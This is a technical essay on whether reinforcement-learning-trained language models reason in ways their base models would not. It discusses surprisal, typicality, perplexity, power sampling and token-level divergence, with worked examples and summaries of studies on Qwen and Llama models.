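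The test thus has two versions, which can give different results. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai compare a text's surprisal with the base model's entropy along that same text. A researcher can instead compare the text's total surprisal with the totals of other outputs from the base model. Suppose an RL-trained model fills its answer with loose associations, so that the base model has an entropy of 2 nats at every position and the chosen tokens have an average surprisal of 2 nats. The text is typical by the first comparison, because its tokens are on average no more surprising than expected. It is atypical by the second, because its total of 4,000 nats is far outside the range of the base model's other outputs. The second comparison is closer to the question of whether the base model would write such an output, since the first takes the preceding tokens as given at each position.

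The second version also does not assume independence or normality. One samples, say, 1,000 outputs from the base model for the same prompt and counts how many have a surprisal at least as extreme as that of the output being tested. If none do, the true share of such outputs is probably below 0.3%.

The sampled outputs should be about as long as the output being tested. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) cites experiments that support approximating a long output's surprisal with a fixed average per token, but also evidence that later tokens are more predictable. If they are, an average measured on 500-token outputs would be too high for 8,000-token ones. If the base model rarely writes 8,000 tokens, there may be almost no samples to compare with a long RL output.

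*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the same convergence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. It converts the average entropy into a branching factor, the number of equally likely options per token that would produce the same effective number of outputs. An entropy of 0.4 nats corresponds to a branching factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. Over 2,000 tokens, that makes about $10^{347}$ effective outputs, and the probability of an ordinary output is tiny because it is the reciprocal of that number.

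### Outputs that are too probable

An output's surprisal can also fall below the typical range. The most probable sequence of 2,000 flips of the 75% coin is 2,000 heads, which has a surprisal of 575 nats, about 26 standard deviations below the mean. This sequence is more than $10^{238}$ times as probable as any one sequence with 500 tails, but so many sequences have about 500 tails that the coin almost always produces one of them.

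Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai illustrate the same point with a two-token model that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 0.47 bits per token. The most probable string repeats one token forever, at 0.15 bits per token, and the least probable alternates between the two, at 3.3 bits. Neither is typical, because typical strings switch tokens about one time in ten. Mudireddy et al. call a text under-typical if its log-perplexity is abnormally high and over-typical if it is abnormally low.

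Greedy decoding from a language model easily produces over-typical text. The entropy at each position is an average of the surprisals of all possible tokens, and the most probable token has the lowest surprisal. The log-perplexity of a text made only of most probable tokens therefore never exceeds its empirical entropy, and is usually well below it. A test that flags only high surprisal would miss this departure from typicality, even when it is large. It would also miss the effect of any training that makes a model choose its base model's most probable tokens more consistently.

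### Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama

To check the theorem, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai generated texts of 512 tokens with GPT-2 and of up to 10,240 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled each token from the 100 most probable, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. In all the examples they show, the log-perplexity stayed within two log-deviations of the empirical entropy. They selected these examples from a few hundred runs, but added plots for six consecutive random seeds as a check against cherry-picking. Typicality does not indicate quality, since some of the very long texts were typical despite being repetitive or ungrammatical.

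They then scored texts that Llama had not written, using the opening of each as the prompt. If a text's next token was not among Llama's 100 most probable, they substituted it for the least probable of the 100. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had log-perplexities several log-deviations above the empirical entropy. This is consistent with a test that distinguishes sources, but it rests on two texts. As they acknowledge, the theorem describes only the model's own texts and leaves open whether other texts can look the same.

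Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were over-typical. Along the *Alice* excerpt, the average entropy was only 0.11 bits (0.076 nats) per token, and the log-perplexity was several log-deviations below that. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai conclude that Llama had memorised the passage from its training data. That is very plausible for a famous book, although a text can be over-typical for other reasons, such as greedy decoding.

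Even so, Llama would hardly ever reproduce a long stretch of *Alice* by sampling. At an entropy of 0.11 bits, the model gives the expected token a probability of roughly 99%, so a sampled text should depart from the book after about 100 tokens. The chance of matching 1,000 tokens in a row is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. By the argument from rarity, a faithful copy of *Alice* would count as new to a model that had memorised it.

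### What the total surprisal leaves out

A sequence can have a typical total surprisal without having familiar content. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a run of 1,500 heads followed by 500 tails has a surprisal of about 1,125 nats, in the middle of the coin's typical range, though nobody would believe it came from independent flips. The total depends on the number of tails, not on where they fall.

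A new approach in a language model's output can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose an RL-trained model begins its solution with a step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, and everything after it is ordinary. The step adds 13.8 nats to the sequence's surprisal, which is 0.3 standard deviations in the worked example. Unusual and predictable passages can also cancel out. If a strange derivation of 300 tokens has a surprisal of 1 nat per token instead of 0.4, it adds 180 nats, and 600 tokens of routine checking at 0.1 nats per token instead of 0.4 subtract 180.

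A sequence likelihood below the range typical of the base model's own outputs is also weak evidence of new content, because odd wording, a change of language or a list of unfamiliar names can each cause it.

The range depends on sampling settings, such as temperature, as well as on the model. A temperature of 1/2 squares each probability and rescales the results, which turns the 75% coin into a 90% coin. A normal run of the 90% coin has about 200 tails in 2,000 flips. Scored with the original probabilities, that run has a surprisal of 795 nats, more than 15 standard deviations below the original coin's mean of 1,125, although only the temperature has changed. Similarly, outputs that an RL-trained model writes at a low temperature may look over-typical beside a base model's outputs at a temperature of 1, even if training had no effect.

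Truncation can have the opposite effect. If the sampler allows only 100 tokens at each step, a single excluded token in a text of thousands makes the total surprisal infinite. Radvand and colleagues treat this as proof that the scoring model did not write the text. That is correct for the truncated model, but without truncation the same model might have chosen the token once in 10,000 attempts.

The prompt matters too, because the theorem holds it fixed. Many RL-trained models learn to answer in a required format, such as putting their reasoning between special markers. If researchers omit the format instructions from the prompt when they score an output with the base model, some of the surprisal will come from a format that the base model was not told to use.

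### Typicality tests and their critics

Researchers have used these tests mostly for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. The usual approach was to flag inputs with a low likelihood, but it failed badly for some image-generating models. Glow, one such model, assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the images of animals and vehicles it was trained on, though it never generated a house number.

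Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers, like the run of 2,000 heads, were individually highly probable but outside the typical set. Their test measures how far the average surprisal of a batch of images is from the training data's average, in either direction. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches from held-out images of the same kind as the training data and chose the distance that 99% of those batches stayed within.

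With the Glow model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of batches of familiar images. Batches help because averaging reduces random variation. In the worked example for language, the mean surprisal of 100 outputs has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, compared with 45 for a single output. Testing a batch can therefore reveal an overall shift between two models that is too small to detect in any one output, but it doesn't identify which outputs are unusual.

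Nalisnick and colleagues also reported failures. When PixelCNN, another image model, was trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged every batch of ten handwritten digits. But it flagged only about 1% of batches of letters in various typefaces, even with 25 images per batch, because the letters had almost exactly the same likelihoods as the clothing. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of images of animals and vehicles overlapped so closely with those of the faces that no threshold could separate them.

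Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also started from the idea that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may differ. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, rejected this explanation and attributed the high likelihoods to errors in the models. They showed that such errors can be very small. If a million genuine images are equally probable, and a model wrongly moves 0.01% of the probability onto 100 unrelated images, each unrelated image becomes slightly more probable than each genuine one, but the model generates an unrelated image only once in 10,000 attempts. They assumed that the true source of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a house number, and admitted that nobody can test this.

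This dispute matters less when comparing an RL-trained model with its base model. The comparison is about what the base model would write, errors included, so the base model's own distribution is by definition the right standard. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density over continuous data changes when the data are described in different coordinates, so even a perfect model's densities may mislead. This criticism also matters less here, because token sequences are discrete and relabelling them one for one does not change their probabilities.

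Two other arguments from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath do carry over. First, they question why the typical set should define what is normal. In the coin example, we could replace the sequence of 1,500 heads followed by 500 tails in the typical set with the run of 2,000 heads. The new set would have the same size and a slightly higher total probability, but it would count the run of heads as normal and the other sequence as foreign. Both sequences look suspicious because other sources, such as a coin with two heads or a person who sorts the results, would make them far more probable, and the typical set doesn't capture this. This agrees with Sober's point that evidence is comparative.

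They also prove that no test on a single sample can beat random guessing against every possible alternative source. Different sources can produce the same distribution of likelihoods, and a test based on likelihood cannot distinguish between them. For example, suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra almost every time and by geometry once in a million attempts, while an RL-trained model always uses geometry. Choosing geometry adds 13.8 nats to a solution's surprisal under the base model. If the geometric solutions are otherwise 13.8 nats more predictable, perhaps because they are a little shorter, their total surprisals can match those of the algebraic solutions. A typicality test would detect nothing unusual, even though the RL-trained model always uses a strategy that the base model almost never uses.

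## Average surprisal per token

Dividing an output's surprisal by its number of tokens makes long and short outputs comparable. Answers of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens that both average 0.4 nats per token have vastly different probabilities but the same perplexity, $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.67 for both answers.

Dividing by length can reverse which of two outputs looks more typical of the base model. In the earlier example, the RL-trained model solves a problem as its base model does and then checks the result for 500 tokens at 0.2 nats each. The check raises the total surprisal from 800 to 900 nats, but it lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.36 nats per token and the perplexity from 1.49 to 1.43. The check therefore makes the output look less typical of the base model by total likelihood but more typical by perplexity.

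Like total surprisal, average surprisal combines the RL-trained model's entropy with its divergence from the base model, so perplexity can fall even when that divergence has grown.

### Published comparisons

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether an RL-trained model's reasoning paths already exist in its base model's output distribution. They randomly picked two of the 30 competition problems in AIME24. Qwen2.5-7B and a GRPO-trained version of it each generated 16 responses to each problem, and OpenAI's o1 generated eight more for comparison. Under the base model, the perplexities of the RL-trained model's responses closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses.

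The sample is very small. An approach that appears in a tenth of a model's outputs has a 19% chance of being absent from 16 responses, and two problems can hardly represent the other 28, let alone mathematics in general.

The result could also have come from poor base-model responses or from the RL-trained model's lower entropy. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples in the prompt, and they mention that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical responses under those conditions. If such responses make up the upper part of the base model's range, training that only eliminates them would leave the lower part. On a different set of competition problems, AMC23, their RL-trained model had an output entropy of 0.22, against 0.47 for the base model at the same temperature. If these figures are in nats per token and the AIME problems are similar, the models could diverge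 by about 0.25 nats per token, or 500 nats over 2,000 tokens, before the RL-trained outputs became as improbable per token under the base model as its own outputs.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked perplexity during training. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, without a KL penalty, and sampled 16 responses to each test problem. As training went on, the perplexity of the RL-trained model's responses under the base model fell, while the perplexity of the base model's original responses, including the correct ones, rose under the RL-trained model.

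A narrowing distribution produces this asymmetry. When the 75% coin becomes a 90% coin, the new coin's flips again have a lower average surprisal under the old probabilities than the old coin's own flips do. But under the new probabilities, the old coin's flips have an average surprisal of 0.65 nats, about twice the new coin's own average.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to how the algorithm learns from its own samples. In their simplified model, a policy chooses among a fixed list of actions, and each update raises a correct action's score in proportion to its current probability. If two correct actions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the first action's score rises four times as fast, so its lead grows. The ideal solution with a KL penalty would instead multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Real training can therefore concentrate probability on the correct outputs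 that were already most likely.

However, their measure averages perplexities, which are exponentials of average surprisal, so a few very bad responses can dominate the result. If 15 responses each average 0.4 nats of surprisal per token and a sixteenth, garbled response averages 3 nats, the mean perplexity is 2.65. Without the garbled response, it is 1.49. Training that only removed rare garbled text would therefore greatly reduce the mean perplexity.

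Nguyen and colleagues also compared the problems on which accuracy improved most with those on which it declined most. Before training, correct solutions had low perplexity in the first group and high perplexity in the second. This fits their account, although the comparison used only three problems per group on each of the two AIME sets.

The third comparison, in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), uses models that write formal mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Kruszewski and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which had already received supervised training on Lean code, and trained it with GRPO and several other methods. They then had each model write 16 solutions to one test problem. All the models' solutions had very similar perplexities under the starting model, without the drop that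 Yue and colleagues found.

GRPO's 16 solutions were all the same sequence, so they give only one data point for perplexity. They also illustrate that a string with low perplexity under the starting model can still become far more probable after training. For a model to have at least a 5% chance of writing a given output 16 times in a row, it must give that output a probability of at least 0.83. If the proof had 300 tokens and a perplexity of 1.2 under the starting model, that model would have given it a probability of about $10^{-24}$. Training would then have turned an output that the starting model would practically never write verbatim into one that the trained model almost always writes. The method of proof could still be an ordinary one for the starting model.

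Kruszewski and colleagues computed each solution's perplexity under both the starting model and the model that wrote it. The difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities is the log-likelihood ratio per token, which cannot be calculated from the starting model's perplexity alone.

### Power sampling and its critics

The comparison covering the most problems comes from Karan and Du (2025). *Reasoning with Sampling* plots the average log-likelihood per token under a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for responses to the 500 competition problems in MATH500. The responses came from the base model, a GRPO-trained version of it, and power sampling, a procedure that uses the base model without further training. The GRPO responses clustered tightly at the highest likelihoods. The power sampling responses also had high likelihoods, but were more spread out.

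Power sampling aims to draw outputs from the distribution

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha},$$

where an $\alpha$ above 1 shifts probability towards outputs that were already probable. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose that a model begins with A 40% of the time and then has only one way to continue, and that it begins with B 60% of the time and then has three equally likely ways to continue. The four complete outputs have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution begins with A 57% of the time, because it squares the probabilities of complete outputs. A temperature of 1/2 squares the probabilities of the first token instead, and A's share falls to 31%.

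Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator for real text, so Karan and Du use an approximate method. It repeatedly picks a random position in the draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' likelihoods. They used $\alpha = 4$ and ten rewrites for each new block of 192 tokens.

This result is a helpful control for the perplexity studies. Power sampling uses only the base model, so its outputs show how likely the unmodified model's text is when a sampler favours high-likelihood sequences. GRPO's outputs have similar likelihoods. But two sets of text can have similar average likelihoods and still contain different reasoning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also dispute that power sampling reaches its target distribution.

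Talwar and colleagues ran the algorithm for 400 rewriting steps. As $\alpha$ increased, it came to accept almost only versions with higher likelihood, then got stuck. A competing method that develops 64 drafts in parallel did no better, since the equivalent of only about eight drafts still carried weight after 64 tokens. They conclude that these methods search for probable text and are largely insensitive to $\alpha$. If so, Karan and Du's plot compares GRPO with a search for high likelihood, and the wider spread of the power samples isn't evidence that GRPO has become narrower than the power distribution itself. This dispute doesn't affect where the GRPO responses fall relative to ordinary base samples.

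The critique also shows that adjusting likelihood for length can matter. Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write several low-temperature answers to each MATH500 problem, then selected one by its likelihood under the model. Selecting by average log-likelihood per token gave 67.2% correct answers, while selecting by total log-likelihood gave 62.6%, slightly below the 63.1% for low-temperature sampling without selection. The difference between the two selection methods was only about one percentage point for the instruction-tuned version and zero for Phi-3.5-mini, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

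They then trained models to match the power distribution more closely, using the base model's log-likelihood as the reward. By the earlier solution for training with a KL penalty, a reward of $\beta(\alpha - 1)\ln p(y \mid x)$ makes the ideal trained model equal to $p_\alpha$. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, it collapsed into giving overly short answers.

Raising whole-sequence probabilities to a power can strongly favor short answers. Suppose that a base model writes answers of 200 tokens half the time and answers of 600 tokens the other half, all at 0.4 nats per token. It then has about $e^{80}$ ordinary short answers, each with a probability of about $e^{-80}$, and about $e^{240}$ long ones, each with a probability of about $e^{-240}$. The greater number of long answers makes up for their lower individual probability. If every probability is raised to the fourth power, it no longer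 does. The short answers now have a total weight of $e^{80} \times e^{-320} = e^{-240}$ and the long ones $e^{240} \times e^{-960} = e^{-720}$, so the power distribution would almost never produce a long answer. The imperfect samplers avoided this, and Karan and Du's power samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and 671 for GRPO.

### The premise reversed

In three of the four comparisons, the RL-trained outputs were more probable per token under the base model than its own ordinary outputs. In the fourth, the Lean experiment, they were about as probable. Once length is accounted for, the argument from rarity would therefore imply that the base model's own samples were the more novel ones in those three cases.

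The whole-sequence likelihood of RL-trained outputs may not even be unusually low. Karan and Du's GRPO responses were 12% longer on average than the base model's, but if their average surprisal per token was more than about 11% lower, their total surprisal would still tend to be lower, making them over-typical under the base model.

These results come from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and from competition mathematics and formal proofs. Training that leads a model to mix languages or adopt an unusual vocabulary could raise perplexity instead.

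### Does low perplexity show that a path was already available?

Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that all the reasoning paths their RL-trained model uses are present in the base model's sampling distribution. The perplexity result alone cannot support this conclusion, but they also rely on comparisons of which problems the two models can solve.

One problem is calling a low-perplexity response "likely". It is more probable than higher-perplexity responses of the same length, but at a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token response still has a probability of only about $10^{-79}$. The claim has to be about the reasoning path, which many responses share, but perplexity measures only a single response.

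Scoring a solution is also easier for a base model than writing it, because the model is given the solution's earlier text at every position. If the solution begins with a substitution that the model would hardly ever try, the substitution has a large surprisal, but only once. The model then predicts the algebra that follows with the substitution already in its context, and that algebra may be entirely routine. Text from stronger models can score well for the same reason, as the solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did in Wu and colleagues' test.

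Length makes such decisive steps almost invisible. Consider a 10,000-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.4 nats, and suppose that ten tokens determine its approach. If the base model gives each of these a probability of $10^{-4}$, they add

$$10 \times \ln 10^4 \approx 92 \text{ nats}$$

to a total of about 4,000. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.409 nats and the perplexity from 1.49 to 1.51. With a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, and treating tokens as independent, the total has a standard deviation of 100 nats, so the ten tokens move it by less than one standard deviation. Yet the probability that the base model makes all ten choices is $10^{-40}$.

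In general, if $k$ decisive tokens each add $a$ nats and the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the shift in standard deviations is

$$\frac{ka}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}.$$

The effect of a few unlikely choices on perplexity shrinks as the answer gets longer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same ten choices would raise the perplexity to 1.64 and the total surprisal by 2.9 standard deviations, which might attract attention. In any answer of more than about 2,100 tokens, they would raise the total by less than two standard deviations. Perplexity is therefore least informative about a handful of choices in long answers, which reasoning models often write.

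The fall in perplexity after training makes low-probability choices even harder to detect from the average. If training lowers the average surprisal of routine tokens from 0.4 to 0.3 nats, the total surprisal of a 10,000-token answer falls by 1,000 nats, enough to offset more than a hundred choices with a probability of $10^{-4}$ each.

The example shows that an ordinary average surprisal doesn't imply that a path is available to the base model. It doesn't show that low-perplexity answers contain new approaches, because the figure of $10^{-40}$ applies to ten exact tokens. The approach itself may be quite common if the base model can reach it through other wording.

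Perplexity also depends on features of the text that have little to do with reasoning. Repetition lowers it, because a model can easily predict a passage already in its context. If a 2,000-token answer averaging 0.4 nats per token is followed by a complete copy of itself averaging 0.01, the copy adds no reasoning but lowers the overall average to 0.205 nats per token and the perplexity from 1.49 to 1.23.

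Formatting can have the opposite effect. Suppose an RL-trained model has learned to put 20 tokens of unfamiliar markers and headings into a 500-token answer, each adding 7 nats to the total surprisal. The perplexity rises from 1.49 to 1.97. This matters less for Yue and colleagues' comparison, since the RL-trained model's reward depended only on correctness and both models received the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues' reward did depend on format, deducting 0.5 points for a wrong answer in the requested box and 1 point for an answer without a box. Their prompt asked for the box, so learning to comply would probably make the responses more predictable under the base model.

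A model's strategy can also change greatly while its perplexity falls. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing Python code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Nguyen and colleagues found that the code solutions almost disappeared during training. The base model could already use both approaches, so the change did not involve a new strategy, but a reader could not detect it from the falling perplexity alone.

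### High-perplexity tails

A training method that leaves more high-perplexity outputs than another may appear to have preserved more of the base model's rare reasoning paths.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, give a reason to doubt this, although their own method aims to recover such paths. Ordinary training with a KL penalty pulls the model towards the base distribution $p$. SAGE pulls it towards $g \cdot p$, where the guide function $g$ is larger for outputs that the researchers want the model to explore. The ideal solution then becomes

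$$q(y \mid x) \propto g(x, y)\, p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In one version, $g$ tends to be larger for tokens with high surprisal under the model being trained. But Lee and colleagues report that surprisal responds mainly to rare wording and unusual numerical expressions, and that it can be high when the reasoning hasn't changed. They prefer entropy, which is high where several continuations are plausible. Entropy is also an imperfect guide, because it often rises when a model restates the problem or describes its general plan.

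If surprisal mostly reflects wording, a heavier high-perplexity tail may contain familiar solutions in unfamiliar words. Such a tail would be especially weak evidence of novelty for the surprisal-based version of SAGE, because the training objective directly favours surprising tokens. An increase in surprising tokens would show that the training had worked as designed, but not that the reasoning had become more varied.

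A model that writes more short answers will also produce more extreme averages at both ends, even if nothing else changes. With a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, the average surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats for a 100-token answer and 0.01 nats for a 10,000-token answer. A higher sampling temperature, a switch of language or a few garbled responses would add to the upper tail. To separate these cases from rare reasoning, a researcher would have to read the high-perplexity outputs, discard the incorrect ones and group the rest by approach.

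## The tokens on which the two models disagree

Averages over a whole output hide a few unusual choices, so some researchers examine the choices one at a time. The best-known example of a rare single choice comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion*, professionals had never played move 37 of the second game in that position. Google estimated the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, using a neural network that DeepMind had trained on human experts' games to give every legal move a probability.

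That network resembles a base model. As Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes, the program first learned from human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. (The resemblance is loose, because AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before each move, and move 37 may owe as much to the search as to the training.)

The game lasted 211 moves. If the network had given each move a probability of 1/2, the whole game would have had a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-64}$, even though none of its moves would have been unusual. Replacing one of those moves with move 37 would raise the total surprisal only from 146 to 155 nats.

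A single rare move is weak evidence of novelty in Go too. Lee, a human player, made move 78 in the fourth game, and Google gave that move the same estimate of 1 in 10,000.

### Comparing next-token distributions

Researchers can compare the two models at every position in an output written by the RL-trained model. For each token $t$, they give both models the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the output, then compare the models' probabilities for token $t$. Both models get the same preceding text, so the comparison measures how they differ at that position, regardless of how they differed earlier.

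*Sparse but Critical*, which Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies this method with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the next-token distributions of the base model and the RL-trained model, and $m_t$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q_t \,\|\, m_t).$$

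The JS divergence is zero if the models agree completely and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. In the toy model of remarks about the number 7, it is zero at the first two positions and 0.24 nats at the third. The KL divergence has no upper limit, and it can become infinite when a sampler discards improbable tokens.

The Qwen team's sampler kept only the most probable tokens that together reached a probability of 0.7, and the team compared the distributions after this truncation. Truncation can hide a change. If a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.95, it is the only token left under either model, and the divergence is zero. Truncation can also exaggerate a change. If there are only two possible tokens and the first one's probability rises from 0.69 to 0.71, the second token survives under the base model but not under the RL-trained model, and the divergence is 0.12 nats. The team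 repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and found the same overall pattern, so truncation probably doesn't explain the main result.

The team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two RL-trained versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL uses GRPO. DAPO uses a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows each update to raise a token's probability further. Each model answered every AIME 2024 problem 32 times. In these answers, the JS divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

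Further training doesn't always produce sparse changes. When the team instead gave Qwen2.5-32B supervised training on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the divergence spread over many more positions. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised model learned from another model's text, while the RL-trained models learned from their own.

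The models disagreed most often near the start of an answer, where the team thinks the model makes its broad decisions. Disagreements became slightly more frequent again towards the end, where the model formats the answer and stops. Numerals and mathematical operators mostly had low divergence. The high-divergence tokens included reasoning terms and fragments of equations, but also common words such as "the", which had low divergence in almost all their other occurrences. A list of "reasoning words" would therefore be a poor guide to where the models differ.

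### How improbable the new choices were

At positions where the JS divergence between the two models exceeded 0.1, the team found that RL training had mostly reordered the base model's most probable tokens, rather than promoting tokens that the base model would practically never use. The RL-trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token, and only its probability had changed.

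At the same positions, only about 5% of DAPO's first choices, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 0.01 under the base model. Experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, suggest that the algorithm affects how often improbable tokens become first choices. DAPO normally lets one update raise a token's relative probability by at most 28%. When this limit was lowered to 20%, fewer improbable tokens became first choices.

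Even 5% of the divergent positions can be many tokens, because an answer can contain hundreds of such positions. In a later experiment with DAPO, the team's procedure flagged about 410 positions per answer, using a slightly lower threshold. If 5% of those positions involved a token with a base probability below 0.01, one answer would contain about 20 such tokens. The team thinks that raising the probability of these tokens may contribute to the improvement in reasoning, but it did not test this separately from the other changes. The tokens might be important steps in a solution or only stylistic habits.

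The rankings also share a weakness with perplexity: the base model may rank a step highly only because the earlier steps are already in its context. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) instead measures where a stronger reasoning model disagrees with the base model along the base model's own output. This shows where the stronger model would have continued differently, but not whether the base model could have generated the stronger model's reasoning.

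### Swapping tokens between the models

The Qwen team tested whether the divergent positions account for the better results by swapping tokens between the models, a procedure it calls cross-sampling. The base model writes an answer, but wherever the JS divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold, the RL-trained model supplies the next token and the base model continues from the altered text. In the reverse experiment, the RL-trained model writes the answer and the base model supplies the tokens at divergent positions.

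For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03 in the forward direction. The RL-trained model supplied about 75 tokens per answer, but roughly half of these were the same tokens the base model had chosen. The other 38, less than 4% of the answer, raised accuracy from about 8% to over 25%, which matches the RL-trained model's accuracy. The table lists the average number of substitutions that changed the token in each experiment.

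| Test and training | Direction | Tokens changed | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base tokens into RL text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base tokens into RL text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
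| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base tokens into RL text | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base tokens into RL text | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The team also capped the number of exchanges and let the main model finish alone. Even the first few exchanges had a measurable effect, and accuracy changed gradually as the cap rose, so no single exchange seems to contain the solution.

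Some recovery is inevitable because cross-sampling makes the mixed text resemble the RL-trained model's, so the informative result is how few substitutions it took. At a threshold of zero, the RL-trained model would supply a token wherever the two distributions differed at all, and the result would be an ordinary sample from that model. For a version that uses the KL divergence with threshold $\varepsilon$, the team also proves that the mixed process's total divergence from the RL-trained model is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of tokens left to the base model. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 900 such tokens, this bound is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy.

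*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that correcting 1–4% of tokens reproduces the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly. Its main experiment decodes deterministically from the base model and inserts the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagree. If both models always take their most probable token, the resulting text must be identical to the RL-trained model's, because every token either already matches or is replaced. The result therefore shows how often the models' preferences differ, but it isn't separate evidence about what causes the gain. A second experiment, which used only the base model's entropy to decide where to insert a token, is more informative. It achieved similar accuracy with about as many insertions.

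The Qwen team observed that the base model's substitutes in the reverse experiment were mostly plausible, and a human reader would often regard them as interchangeable with the original tokens, yet accuracy collapsed. This complicates the link between tokens and strategies, because a small difference in wording can make a model less likely to finish a familiar solution correctly without changing its approach.

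### Whether power sampling recovers the gain

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on outputs that the base model already favours, power sampling, which favours whole outputs with a high base probability, should recover much of the improvement without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised the average accuracy of a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They ran power sampling with Karan and Du's algorithm and the same exponent, $\alpha = 4$, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

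On MATH500, which is easier, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base slightly, from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B.

Power sampling recovered hardly anything on AIME. Its combined accuracy across the separate years was about 10.9%, against 9.9% for ordinary sampling in the same experiment and 11.7% for greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both the 2024 and 2025 problems.

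This is evidence against the simplest account of reinforcement learning as sharpening, but the sampler may have caused part of the result. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Talwar and colleagues doubt that such samplers reach their target distribution. They also found that choosing the best of several ordinary samples by a suitable score recreates most of the samplers' gains. The AIME result therefore applies to the algorithm and does not show what exact samples from the power distribution would achieve.

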